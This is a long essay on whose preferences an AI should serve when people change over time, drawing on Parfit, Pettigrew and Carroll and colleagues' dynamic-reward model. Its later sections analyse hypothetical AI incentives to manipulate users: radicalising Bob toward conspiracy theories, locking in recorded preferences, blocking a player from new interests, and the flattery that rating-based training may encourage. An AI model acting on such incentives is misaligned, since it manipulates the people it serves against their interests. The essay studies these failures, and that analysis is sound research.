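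Results from other countries suggest that the balance between cohort replacement and change within cohorts depends on the subject. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared answers to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They divided the variation they could explain from people's cohort alone by the variation they could explain if each cohort could also change over time. A ratio close to 1 means that changes within cohorts explain almost nothing more. Ratios tended to be higher for topics that people find hard to talk about. This may be because these beliefs are central to how people see the world, or because people rarely hear views that would make them reconsider. Either way, a snapshot may miss more of the change on sensitive moral questions than on everyday ones. The surveys sampled different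 people each time, though, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

Abortion is a sensitive subject that doesn't fit this pattern. According to *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, American generations differ little in their support for legal abortion, but overall opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and sharply more conservative in the early 2000s, and was at its most liberal in 2022. Designers who took a snapshot in the mid-1990s would have recorded noticeably different preferences than they would have ten years later, even though most of the same people were alive on both dates.

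Cohort replacement can make a snapshot of a population's preferences outdated even if it remains accurate for everyone in it. Suppose 40 out of 100 adults favour Keep, and nobody changes their mind. Each year, two of the original 100 die, regardless of their views, and two young adults take their place. If 70 percent of the young adults favour Keep, support rises by 0.6 percentage points a year and passes 50 percent after 17 years. Designers who resurveyed the surviving members of the original group would find their record still accurate, because 40 percent of the survivors would still favour Keep.

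In this example, letting Ann and Ben update their scores would capture none of the change, while adding the preferences of people like Cara and Dev would capture all of it. Real adults do change their minds, so updating their preferences would capture part of the change that Hout describes, but only part. Ann's and Ben's concern for Cara is likely to make up the rest only if they want her to have whatever she values, since their own view of what is good for her probably rests on values they formed early in life.

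### What a conversation with an AI can change

Nearly all of this survey evidence predates the wide use of chatbots, so it may understate how much people's views will change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can persuade people, using four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a human or an AI tried to change a participant's attitude on an issue in a typed conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of control conversations.

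In the first two experiments, AI systems shifted attitudes by 13.9 percentage points on average. The elite debaters, who had competed at world championships, shifted them by 6 points less, even though they could prepare in advance and win cash bonuses. The gap was still about 4 points after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. In the third experiment, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations shifted attitudes by 5.9 points less than the AI did.

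The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. With those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

The fourth experiment measured real donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group. Those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity gave about 7 pence more.

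In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes a second time, between five and ten months after the conversation. The figures below are shifts in percentage points, compared with the control group:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 |

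About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Most of the shift in people's preferences wears off, but an AI whose objective is fixed soon after the conversation would keep all of it. Suppose an AI argues for Keep to Ann and Ben just before the fixing date, and that 12.9 percentage points correspond to 1.29 points on their ten-point scales. If each of them lowers their score for Use by that much and raises their score for Keep by the same amount, the totals become 13.42 for Use and 14.58 for Keep. Ten months later, when only 0.19 points of each shift remain, the totals would be 15.62 and 12.38. Ann and Ben would favour Use again, but the AI would still follow Keep. Persuasion could just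 as easily lock in Use when people's longer-term views favour Keep.

The remaining 1.9 points may matter too, because the conversations lasted a median of only 14 minutes. Someone who talks with AI systems every day for years will have thousands of conversations. The experiments don't show whether later conversations add to the effect of the first, and the effects of systems that argue for different positions might cancel out. But if many people use the same few systems, and those systems lean the same way, the shifts won't cancel out as random slips do.

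The effect could also be weaker outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid, and that people might not otherwise give a persuader their attention for so long. They also note that messages tend to differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness.

That makes ranked feeds relevant, because they control which messages people see and how often. Kanwal and Tran argue that digital platforms spread preferences less through direct persuasion than through patterns of exposure, as ranking and feedback affect what people notice and whom they hear from. For example, a feed could change what Ann thinks is normal without showing her an argument. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If they are right, counting persuasive conversations would miss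 much of the influence that AI systems already have.

### A changed opinion or a changed value?

Someone who changes their opinion on a policy may still care about the same things. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Ann's opinion of Use and Keep is mostly about practical goals, since it depends on what she expects each policy to do. If an AI gives her 37 reasons to think the resource is running out, she may switch to Keep because she wants her family to be secure, which is also why she used to favour Use.

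Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes on particular issues and a single donation, so their results don't show that a chatbot can change someone's basic values. They also don't rule out such a change in people who use chatbots for years. The panel surveys covered topics from abortion to churchgoing, and we can't infer from a stable answer to one question that the value behind it is stable too.

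Designers could try to make a snapshot last longer by recording people's basic values and letting the AI work out which policies serve those values. Ann's switch to Keep would then require no new record, because the AI can find out how much of the resource is left. Misleading her about the facts just before the fixing date would also matter less.

Such general values, however, give the AI very little guidance. Ann and Ben may both care about security and prosperity, but the AI's objective must also reflect how much of one each would give up for the other. To find out, the designers would have to ask about particular choices, and the answers may again depend on the day and on whom Ann has just been talking to.

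Basic values can also change between generations. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. Large international surveys link differences in values to economic security and the stability of institutions. Ann's basic values might therefore stay the same for the rest of her life, while Cara's would depend partly on whether she grew up under Use or Keep.

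## Which version of a person should count?

Even if the designers could forecast exactly how Ann's preferences will change, they would still have to decide which version of Ann the AI should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with even one person once that person's preferences change. This problem arises even without manipulation, though manipulation makes it worse.

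In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as his corrupted later self, but in middle age he does ask for her consent.

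His wife might feel that he can't release her, because she made her promise to a young man who in a sense no longer exists. Parfit finds this plausible, but people of sound mind can normally cancel their earlier instructions. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes and then begs for one, you can refuse because craving clouds his judgement, but nothing clouds the Russian's judgement.

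If an AI takes the wife's place, what it should do depends on which Russian it serves:

- The man who gave the instruction: the AI refuses to revoke the document.
- The man living through each period: the AI lets the middle-aged man keep his land, because he is the one who would have to live without it.
- The old man looking back: if the AI can foresee that he will regret signing, it doesn't help him sign in the first place.
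- All of them, with weights: the answer depends on the weights.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday version. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. She may be giving in to a craving, like the smoker, or she may have decided after some thought that she would rather enjoy her meals.

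### The self at the fixing date

A snapshot objective serves people as they were on the fixing date. The best argument for this is that people can only judge by their present values. Parfit uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If these are only tastes, he would be prudent to keep both ways of life open. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, Parfit argues, he can't rationally give them the same weight as values he thinks justified. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because if Ann can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement, she has in effect already changed her mind.

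But later Ann can use the same argument. She too must give priority to the values she holds at the time, and by then those favour Keep. The argument supports each Ann in acting on her own values while she has them, but it doesn't entitle early Ann to decide for later Ann. It also concerns what a person has reason to do herself, and an AI that serves Ann doesn't have to share her outlook at either date.

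Parfit's own life is a hard case. From age 7 to 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later came to prefer another career. An AI acting on his preferences at 20 would have kept steering him towards poetry while he was trying to write philosophy. Carroll and colleagues adapt this into an example in which an AI assistant could motivate a man called Derek to become a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it.

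### Do abandoned desires still count?

A snapshot of someone's preferences gradually becomes a record of past desires. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes two philosophers who question whether such desires should count. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to decide partly by what they wanted ten years ago. Richard Hare wanted to be an engine driver when he was a small boy, and he asks whether that should matter if someone offers him the job when he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

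Parfit argues that which version of a person should count depends on the desire. Some desires are conditional on your still having them. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it then. Other desires are unconditional, as when you meet a stranger on a train, hear about her ambitions and strongly want her to succeed, while knowing that you will soon forget her. Parfit also imagines that for fifty years he wants Venice to survive, wants to be one of the people who save it, and pays regularly into a Venice preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. The question is whether he still has a reason to pay.

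Someone who no longer wants to save Venice because he now thinks it isn't worth saving can reasonably ignore his old desire, since it depended on a judgement he rejects. But people also lose desires without changing their view of what is worthwhile. Parfit no longer has any wish to write poems, though he never decided that poetry was less important than he had thought, and he finds it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write them.

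Designers could distinguish conditional desires from unconditional ones. If Ann wants Use only as long as she goes on wanting it, an accurate record of her preference would include that condition. The AI could then stop following Use if it learned that she had changed her mind, without anyone updating its objective. So some of the harm a snapshot does to later selves comes from recording conditional preferences as unconditional. But recording the condition doesn't help with the Russian, who wanted the peasants to have his land even if he later changed his mind.

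Pettigrew argues that even abandoned desires can have some weight. In one example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up evenings with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and committed herself to physics, and now she has offers from a band and a university. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wishes settle a close decision. Blandine's earlier selves also made sacrifices, and without their studying she would have no university place, so she can reasonably give their wishes some weight too. Pettigrew thinks she is obliged to, because she has justly benefited from what they gave up.

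This gives early Ann a claim on later Ann only if early Ann made a sacrifice that benefits later Ann. Under Use, early Ann does nearly the opposite, since later Ann has to manage with what remains of the stock.

### The self living through each moment

Designers could instead apply the earlier rule to Ann's successive selves, scoring each period by the preferences of the self living through it. This is appealing because later Ann has to live with a depleted resource that early Ann will never experience. The rule also respects people's freedom to change their minds.

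To apply it to the example, we can treat Ann's and Ben's scores as points per year. Suppose the AI must choose one policy for forty years and Ann changes her mind after ten. Use gets 190 points from Ann and 240 from Ben, while Keep gets 310 from Ann and 320 from Ben, so Keep wins by 630 to 430. If Ann changes her mind after thirty years instead, Use wins by 570 to 530, because her earlier preferences count for thirty years rather than ten.

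As with whole populations, the rule ignores what people want for periods they don't live through. The young Russian wanted the peasants to own the land decades later, but a different version of him lives through that period, so the AI ignores the young man's wish when judging it. If Parfit spent fifty years trying to save Venice and a flood destroyed it after his death, the flood would not change his score. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to say or to deny that his life would have gone less well because his work was in vain.

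Another problem is that people tend to prefer nearer rewards just because they are nearer. In one of Parfit's examples, someone looking ahead in March prefers a larger reward in June to a smaller one in May. By the end of April, the preference has reversed because the smaller reward is close. An AI that always acted on the latest preference would spend weeks preparing for the larger reward and then take the smaller one in May.

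### The final self looking back

Perhaps the AI should serve the person who has been through everything and can look back on it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives the strongest support for this idea. Some experiences teach us something we couldn't have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some also change what we value. Becoming a parent can do both, so people deciding whether to have a child may be unable to tell how much they would value being a parent. Early Ann may be in a similar position if she has never lived in a world without the resource. The final Ann has the relevant experience, and her scores, added to Ben's, favour Keep by 17 to 9.

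But people's later approval may depend on what they chose. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears, but she will have a different child. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child too much to swap them for any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait. Yet almost everyone thinks she should wait. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar concern about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Pettigrew explains in a later paper on this concern that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

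The last self may also be a poor judge. Bill, in another of Pettigrew's examples, has been an atheist all his adult life and has always wanted to face death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his final self counted, an hour of fear would outweigh decades of conviction. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't really changed and that he is giving in to temptation. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* when she still expects to live for many years. She has a car accident on her way home and asks for a priest as she is dying. Bill and Brenda make the same final request, so an AI would have to know how each came to make it.

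### A weighted combination of selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the selves' utilities. If we ignore uncertainty, the score of an option *x* is

$$S(x) = \sum_{t} \alpha_{x,t} \, u_{x,t}(x)$$

Here $u_{x,t}(x)$ is how much the person would value *x* at time *t* if she had chosen it, and $\alpha_{x,t}$ is the weight given to her self at that time. The weights for each option add up to 1.

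For example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation. She now scores the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she expects to take on the values of the job and score it at 10. If she goes into conservation, she will still score that job at 5. If her present score has weight α and her future score has weight 1 − α, the police job gets 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation gets 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

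The formula never compares how one future self ranks the two options. Pettigrew defends this with an example about two set menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. After either pill you would prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, but you should clearly choose the first menu, because you would love what it gives you.

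For Ann, let *p* be the share of her weight that belongs to her early self, with the rest going to her later self. Ben's scores stay the same, so the totals are

$$\text{Use: } 10p + 3(1-p) + 6 = 9 + 7p$$

$$\text{Keep: } 4p + 9(1-p) + 8 = 17 - 5p$$

Use wins only when 12*p* > 8, or *p* > 2/3. With equal shares, Keep wins 14.5 to 12.5. Ben leans towards Keep, and without him Use would need only a little more than half of Ann's weight.

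Pettigrew finds few strict requirements on how people set the weights, and these are closer to moral obligations than to rules of rationality. But he suggests that people give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to, which may be those who made sacrifices for them or who share their memories and beliefs, or their values. This follows Parfit, who thinks that psychological connection is most of what matters in a person's survival, and that it comes in degrees. Parfit (1973) compares it to kinship, in which a remote cousin is as much a relative as a parent is, but a less close one.

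Weighting by closeness suits a person who is deciding for herself, but the result still depends on when the snapshot is taken. Suppose each Ann gives the other less than half the weight she gives herself. If the designers ask early Ann, *p* is above 2/3 and the AI follows Use. If they ask later Ann, *p* is below 1/3 and the AI follows Keep.

Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities but expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, and gives his future self less weight the more its values differ from his present ones, so the older Fernando can't win just by feeling strongly. This creates a related problem for a snapshot, because the more strongly later Ann objects to Use, the less her objection would count.

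Arif Ahmed has argued that people who give more weight to selves closer to their present one can be exploited. Their preferences typically reverse as time passes, so a series of offers can leave them worse off at some times and never better off. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes them irrational. An AI with a snapshot objective would avoid such reversals because its weights never change, but those weights would be set permanently by the person's self at the time the objective was fixed.

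Matthias Hild objected that this kind of averaging can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew's 2018 draft illustrates this with someone deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, but it uses probabilities that don't fit the parent's own beliefs. In the draft, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1 if we treat adoption as a single outcome. If we distinguish between Sophie turning out to be an introvert and an extrovert, adopting drops to 0. The drop comes from including a one-in-three chance that the parent will become certain about Sophie's temperament and be wrong. With probabilities that fit the parent's beliefs, adopting scores 2 on both descriptions, so the example doesn't show the problem Hild raised. That problem can still arise if the weights depend on what the person later learns. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in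 enough detail to cover everything any of the person's selves will ever care about, but designers can hardly draw up such a list for Ann in advance.

### Forecasting a self that depends on the policy

The threshold of 2/3 assumes that Ann will change in the same way whatever the AI does. But she may change her mind only because she sees the stock running out, or she may get used to whichever policy the AI follows. Pettigrew's formula scores each policy by the selves who would live under it, so these possibilities lead to different results:

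| How Ann changes | Later Ann's score for Use, if the AI follows Use | Later Ann's score for Keep, if the AI follows Keep | Use wins if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same way under both policies | 3 | 9 | 2/3 |
| Only under Use | 3 | 4 | 3/7 |
| She gets used to either policy | 10 | 9 | 1/5 |

With equal shares, Keep scores higher, 14.5 to 12.5, if Ann changes the same way under both policies. But Use scores higher, 12.5 to 12, if she changes only under Use, and 16 to 14.5 if she gets used to whichever policy is chosen. Designers who agreed on how much each version of Ann should count could still choose opposite policies because they made different forecasts of how she would change.

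If Ann changes only under Use, later Ann will also prefer whichever policy the AI didn't follow. Pettigrew describes a novelist in the same position. If she writes her book, writing it will raise her standards until the book falls short of them, and if she doesn't, she will always wish she had. Krister Bykvist gives a similar example of someone considering marriage who will later be dissatisfied with either choice.

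People who make a bad forecast about themselves can often change course. Aneri, for example, can leave the police if she doesn't come to like the job. Designers who fix Ann's later scores on one date can't change course. They also can't use panel surveys, which measure how much people change, to learn how she would develop under an untried policy.

A person's future values would have to be inferred from other people. Pettigrew defends this method in reply to Paul. Someone who can't imagine parenthood can still ask parents how much they value it. In Pettigrew's made-up figures, 30 percent of parents score it at −12, 60 percent at 3 and 10 percent at 10. The expected score is therefore −0.8, which the person can compare with the score for remaining childless. Paul objects that people who decide this way are alienated from the decision, because they rely on data about others instead of their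 own point of view. Pettigrew answers that they consult the data because it is evidence about what they themselves will value.

His answer seems right for someone who gathers the evidence and then makes her own choice. It is weaker for Ann, because the designers would make the forecast and the AI would act on it. The philosopher Sarah Moss raises another objection, which applies to any forecaster. About 0.7 percent of people die in a given year, but you can't infer from this that a particular man's risk is 0.7 percent, since the risk may be quite different for people of his age and sex. A forecast of Ann's values similarly depends on which people the designers take to be like her.

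Leaving the AI to fill in later Ann's scores as she ages would have the same drawback as with Cara's, and it wouldn't restore any stock the AI had already spent. The designers would still have to choose *p* on the fixing date, and if they asked Ann, they would get early Ann's opinion of how much early Ann should count.

### How far are selves like different people?

Adding up the preferences of Ann's earlier and later selves looks much like adding up Ann's and Ben's. Both sums need a common scale, since a 9 from later Ann may not mean the same as a 9 from earlier Ann. Later Ann also resembles Cara in that what she will be like depends on what the AI does.

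But if designers count a person's earlier and later selves separately, they should divide that person's weight among them. If early Ann and late Ann each had the same weight as Ben, Ann would have twice as much influence as Ben just because she had changed her mind.

One person's selves at different times also differ morally from separate people. Most of us think it reasonable for Ann to go through something painful now for a greater benefit later, but not to put Ben through it for her benefit. Parfit thinks this contrast is less deep than it appears, because only physical and psychological connections hold a person's life together. In *Comments* (1986), he claims that compensating one moment of a life for another is as problematic as compensating one person for another. Some critics, drawing on Kant, reply that even if Parfit is right about what persons are, people have practical grounds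 for treating themselves as unified when they deliberate. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly, 2008) argues that these replies fail. Whoever is right, Ann has only one body, and her later self inherits her earlier self's health and debts, while Ben doesn't.

Memory also makes a person's earlier and later selves unlike two separate people. Later Ann can usually remember why she once favoured Use. If she changed her mind after thinking it over, she has already considered early Ann's reasons and rejected them, so giving early Ann a separate weight may count those reasons twice. Ben has never held Ann's view, and his disagreement doesn't show that he has considered her reasons. This argument doesn't work if Ann drifted from one view to the other, as Parfit drifted away from poetry.

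If Ann promises Ben something, only Ben can release her, but she can release herself from a promise to herself whenever she likes. This is why the Russian needed his wife to make the promise. Parfit also notes that you can clearly promise to help a friend and all of her later selves, but it is less clear that you can commit your own later selves to helping her. An AI with a snapshot objective would hold Ann to her earlier preferences as strictly as the Russian's wife held him to his, though his wife could at least have broken her promise if she had come to think his new values were wiser.

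Finally, we hold people responsible for what they did in the past. Parfit thinks this responsibility fades as they change. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty, and who may no longer deserve punishment. But even if later Ann's responsibility for early Ann's choice has faded, it is still more than Ben has for anything Ann did without him. It may therefore be fairer to make later Ann live with the results of that choice than to impose them on Cara, who had no part in it. That depends on whether early Ann really made a choice. The Russian knew he was binding himself when he signed the document, whereas Ann may only have answered questions about Use and Keep, without knowing that the AI would act on her answers for the rest of her life.

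## What if the AI shapes the preferences it serves?

An AI that acts on Ann's answers for the rest of her life will also affect what she comes to want. Russell worried that a machine may shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. A snapshot objective scores the AI only on what Ann wanted on the fixing date, so the AI's score stays the same if it talks her into liking Use even more next year. Carroll and colleagues found in a mathematical model that a snapshot objective can still give an AI reason to change people.

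### A model in which the AI's actions change the person

Researchers who train AI systems by trial and error usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one with some probability, and a reward function scores what happened. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function, which stands for what the person wants, never changes.

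In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model has five parts:

- $S$ is the set of possible states of the world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind that the person could be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*.
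- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the number of points that a person in state of mind *θ* gives to that step.

The transition $T$ covers the world and the person jointly, so one action can change both the outcome and the person who judges it. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, since methods that learn from clicks or ratings can't separate the three.

A person in one state of mind can score any step, including steps they may live through in a different one. Ann can say today how she wants the AI to treat her in ten years, even if she will disagree by then. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Somebody then has to decide which scores the AI should use, because the mathematics doesn't settle this. Once they have decided, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov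 decision process again, though the AI may have to keep track of the whole history.

### How an AI can gain by changing Bob

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step. He gives each step these points:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
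|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

In his ordinary state, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even when he would believe them. When he does believe them, he wants the AI always to show them, even if he later stops believing. No policy scores best under both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designers score each step by Bob's view at that step. The AI loses 100 points when it first shows him a conspiracy theory, because ordinary Bob hates it. At the next step he is a believer, so showing him another earns 100. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H* and influencing him every time earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1):

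| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (Carroll and colleagues list influence as the best policy at every horizon in an appendix, but their own numbers show that it pays only from the third step.)

To say that the AI influenced Bob, we need to know how his views would have developed without it. The model's baseline is an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their views could develop, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences the person. This definition includes side effects. If an AI gains points only for behaving randomly, and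 random behaviour happens to change people's views, its objective creates an influence incentive even though the AI gains nothing from the change itself.

Many recommender systems work roughly like the AI in Bob's example, because they learn from clicks, and a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. One could argue in defence of this scoring that Bob really is better off as a believer if the numbers are right, but this assumes that we can compare and add points from different states of mind. If ordinary Bob scored the first step at −10,000 instead of −100 because he minds it so much, the believer could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

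Carroll and colleagues also describe a case that is harder to defend. A person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. After being influenced, the same person gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence, so both versions would rather the AI did nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 points, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 25. The AI therefore influences the person, against the preference both versions share, because the changed person gives every option more points. Someone who thinks more points mean a happier person might accept this, but the AI would then be pursuing happiness rather than doing what the person prefers.

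Designers could stop the AI from planning three steps ahead, which would protect Bob. But a recommender that plans only one step ahead is rewarded for serving clickbait, because the loss of users' trust comes too late to count. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, though a longer horizon can reward other kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. Limiting the horizon can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a system picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest session, and the developer keeps retraining it on users' responses. If its predictions are accurate enough, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans far ahead.

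### Two ways a snapshot can still change people

Under a snapshot, the person's initial state of mind, $\theta_0$, scores every step:

$$U = \sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

If the designers record ordinary Bob's preferences, the AI never shows him a conspiracy theory, because the approval he would give as a believer doesn't count toward its objective. The snapshot then works as its defenders hope.

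But the designers may record Bob's preferences when he is already a believer. The AI then shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he stops believing, he will want the AI to leave him alone, but the AI will still use his recorded preferences, which score inaction at −100 and influence at 100, so it will turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term that others use for the possibility that advanced AI will entrench the values of whole societies.

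An AI can also lock in a preference by preventing people from trying anything else. In the video game Overcooked, players put onions into pots and deliver plates of soup. In one version, a human player enjoys a task more after doing it. A player who starts out caring only about the score and delivering plates could easily raise the score by dropping an onion into a pot, but would then start to like handling onions and deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves the player's original tastes therefore has a reason to block the way to the pot, which would keep the player from discovering the new interest.

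The same could happen to Ann. Her later scores don't affect the AI's objective, but if she stops cooperating with Use or campaigns against it, the AI may do worse by her old scores. That gives the AI a reason to keep her in favour of Use.

An AI that serves a snapshot of a person's preferences can also cause those preferences to change. Derek, the would-be poet, takes up the life because the AI motivates him to, then comes to dislike it and now values each step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. It gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of giving him what he used to want.

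In another example, the AI must change a preference to satisfy it. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This outcome scores a perfect 0 under his recorded preferences but −5 under his anxious ones. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is rather implausible. All these cases are invented and simple, so they show that a snapshot can fail in these ways but not how often a real one would.

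The failures also depend on what the designers record. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the model's reward functions score one step at a time and can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. A snapshot of preferences over whole futures could include scores for such changes. Suppose Ann scores Use at 10 if she stays free to change her mind, but at 2 if the AI manipulates her into supporting it. Ben scores Use at 6, so manipulating Ann lowers its total from 16 to 8, below the 12 for Keep. The AI therefore has a strong reason not to manipulate her.

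This protects Ann only if she has thought about manipulation and the designers ask her about it. It wouldn't help Derek, who wants to be a poet even if that makes him unhappy. If the designers record Bob's preferences while he is a believer, he may well want the AI to restore his belief whenever he starts to doubt.

### Eight answers to whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare the snapshot with seven other objectives. They differ mainly in whose view scores each step:

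| Objective | Whose view the AI uses | Why it appeals | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at that step | That version of the person lives through the step | It rewards changing people so that they give higher scores, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any means of winning approval pays |
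| Initial reward (the snapshot) | The person's view at the start | Later changes of view seem to earn nothing | It can lock in views, or change people as it changed Derek |
| Natural-shifts reward | The views the person would have had without the AI | It allows change without rewarding the AI for causing it | It gives up on improving on those views, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's view at that step, with a ban on altering how their views develop | It rules out influence | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
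| Myopic reward | The person's present view, one step ahead | The AI can't plan for later gains from influence | It can favour clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct, as in CEV | If one view is right, the AI should use it | Somebody has to choose the view, and serving it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could reach, compared with inaction | No version of the person considers the AI worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

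Chatbot developers often train on ratings that people give after reading an answer. This practice resembles the final-reward objective and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users, since flattery can improve the rating. The resemblance is loose because most training methods don't specify what should happen when people change.

The natural-shifts objective is the closest to a repaired snapshot. The AI forecasts how the person's views would change if it did nothing, then scores each step by the views forecast for that time. Suppose Ann would change her mind after ten years with or without the AI. Over forty years, the AI then follows Keep, as it did when each self scored its own period. Persuading her to stay with Use wouldn't raise the AI's score, because it would still judge the later years by the views she would have had without it. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet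 if nobody had helped him, so the AI still pushes him into a life he will dislike.

This objective also requires the designers to say what inaction is. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, but concede the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For an AI in charge of Ann and Ben's resource, inaction could mean leaving the stock untouched, which amounts to Keep, or letting people go on spending it, which may amount to Use. A world "without the AI" might also still contain many other AI systems that influence Ann.

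ParetoUD instead requires every version of the person that could come about to find the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. The name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass, the AI follows one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both of them and the undecided Taylor agree that either career is better than staying stuck. The AI may therefore encourage either one. The test also avoids comparing points between states of mind, because each version only compares two policies on its own scale.

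The problem with this test is that it gives every version of the person a veto, so in Ann's case whichever policy the designers call inaction wins. If inaction means Keep, later Ann vetoes Use, which she scores at 3, against 9 for Keep. If inaction means Use, early Ann vetoes Keep, which she scores at 4, against 10 for Use. Kanwal and Tran object instead that inaction always passes the test, so the AI would probably often do nothing. But inaction loses whenever another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as in Taylor's case.

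A more persuasive AI would face more vetoes. The test covers every state of mind the AI could bring about, so Bob the believer has a veto even if the AI never creates him. If an AI could talk people into almost any view, some possible version of Ann might object to everything except inaction.

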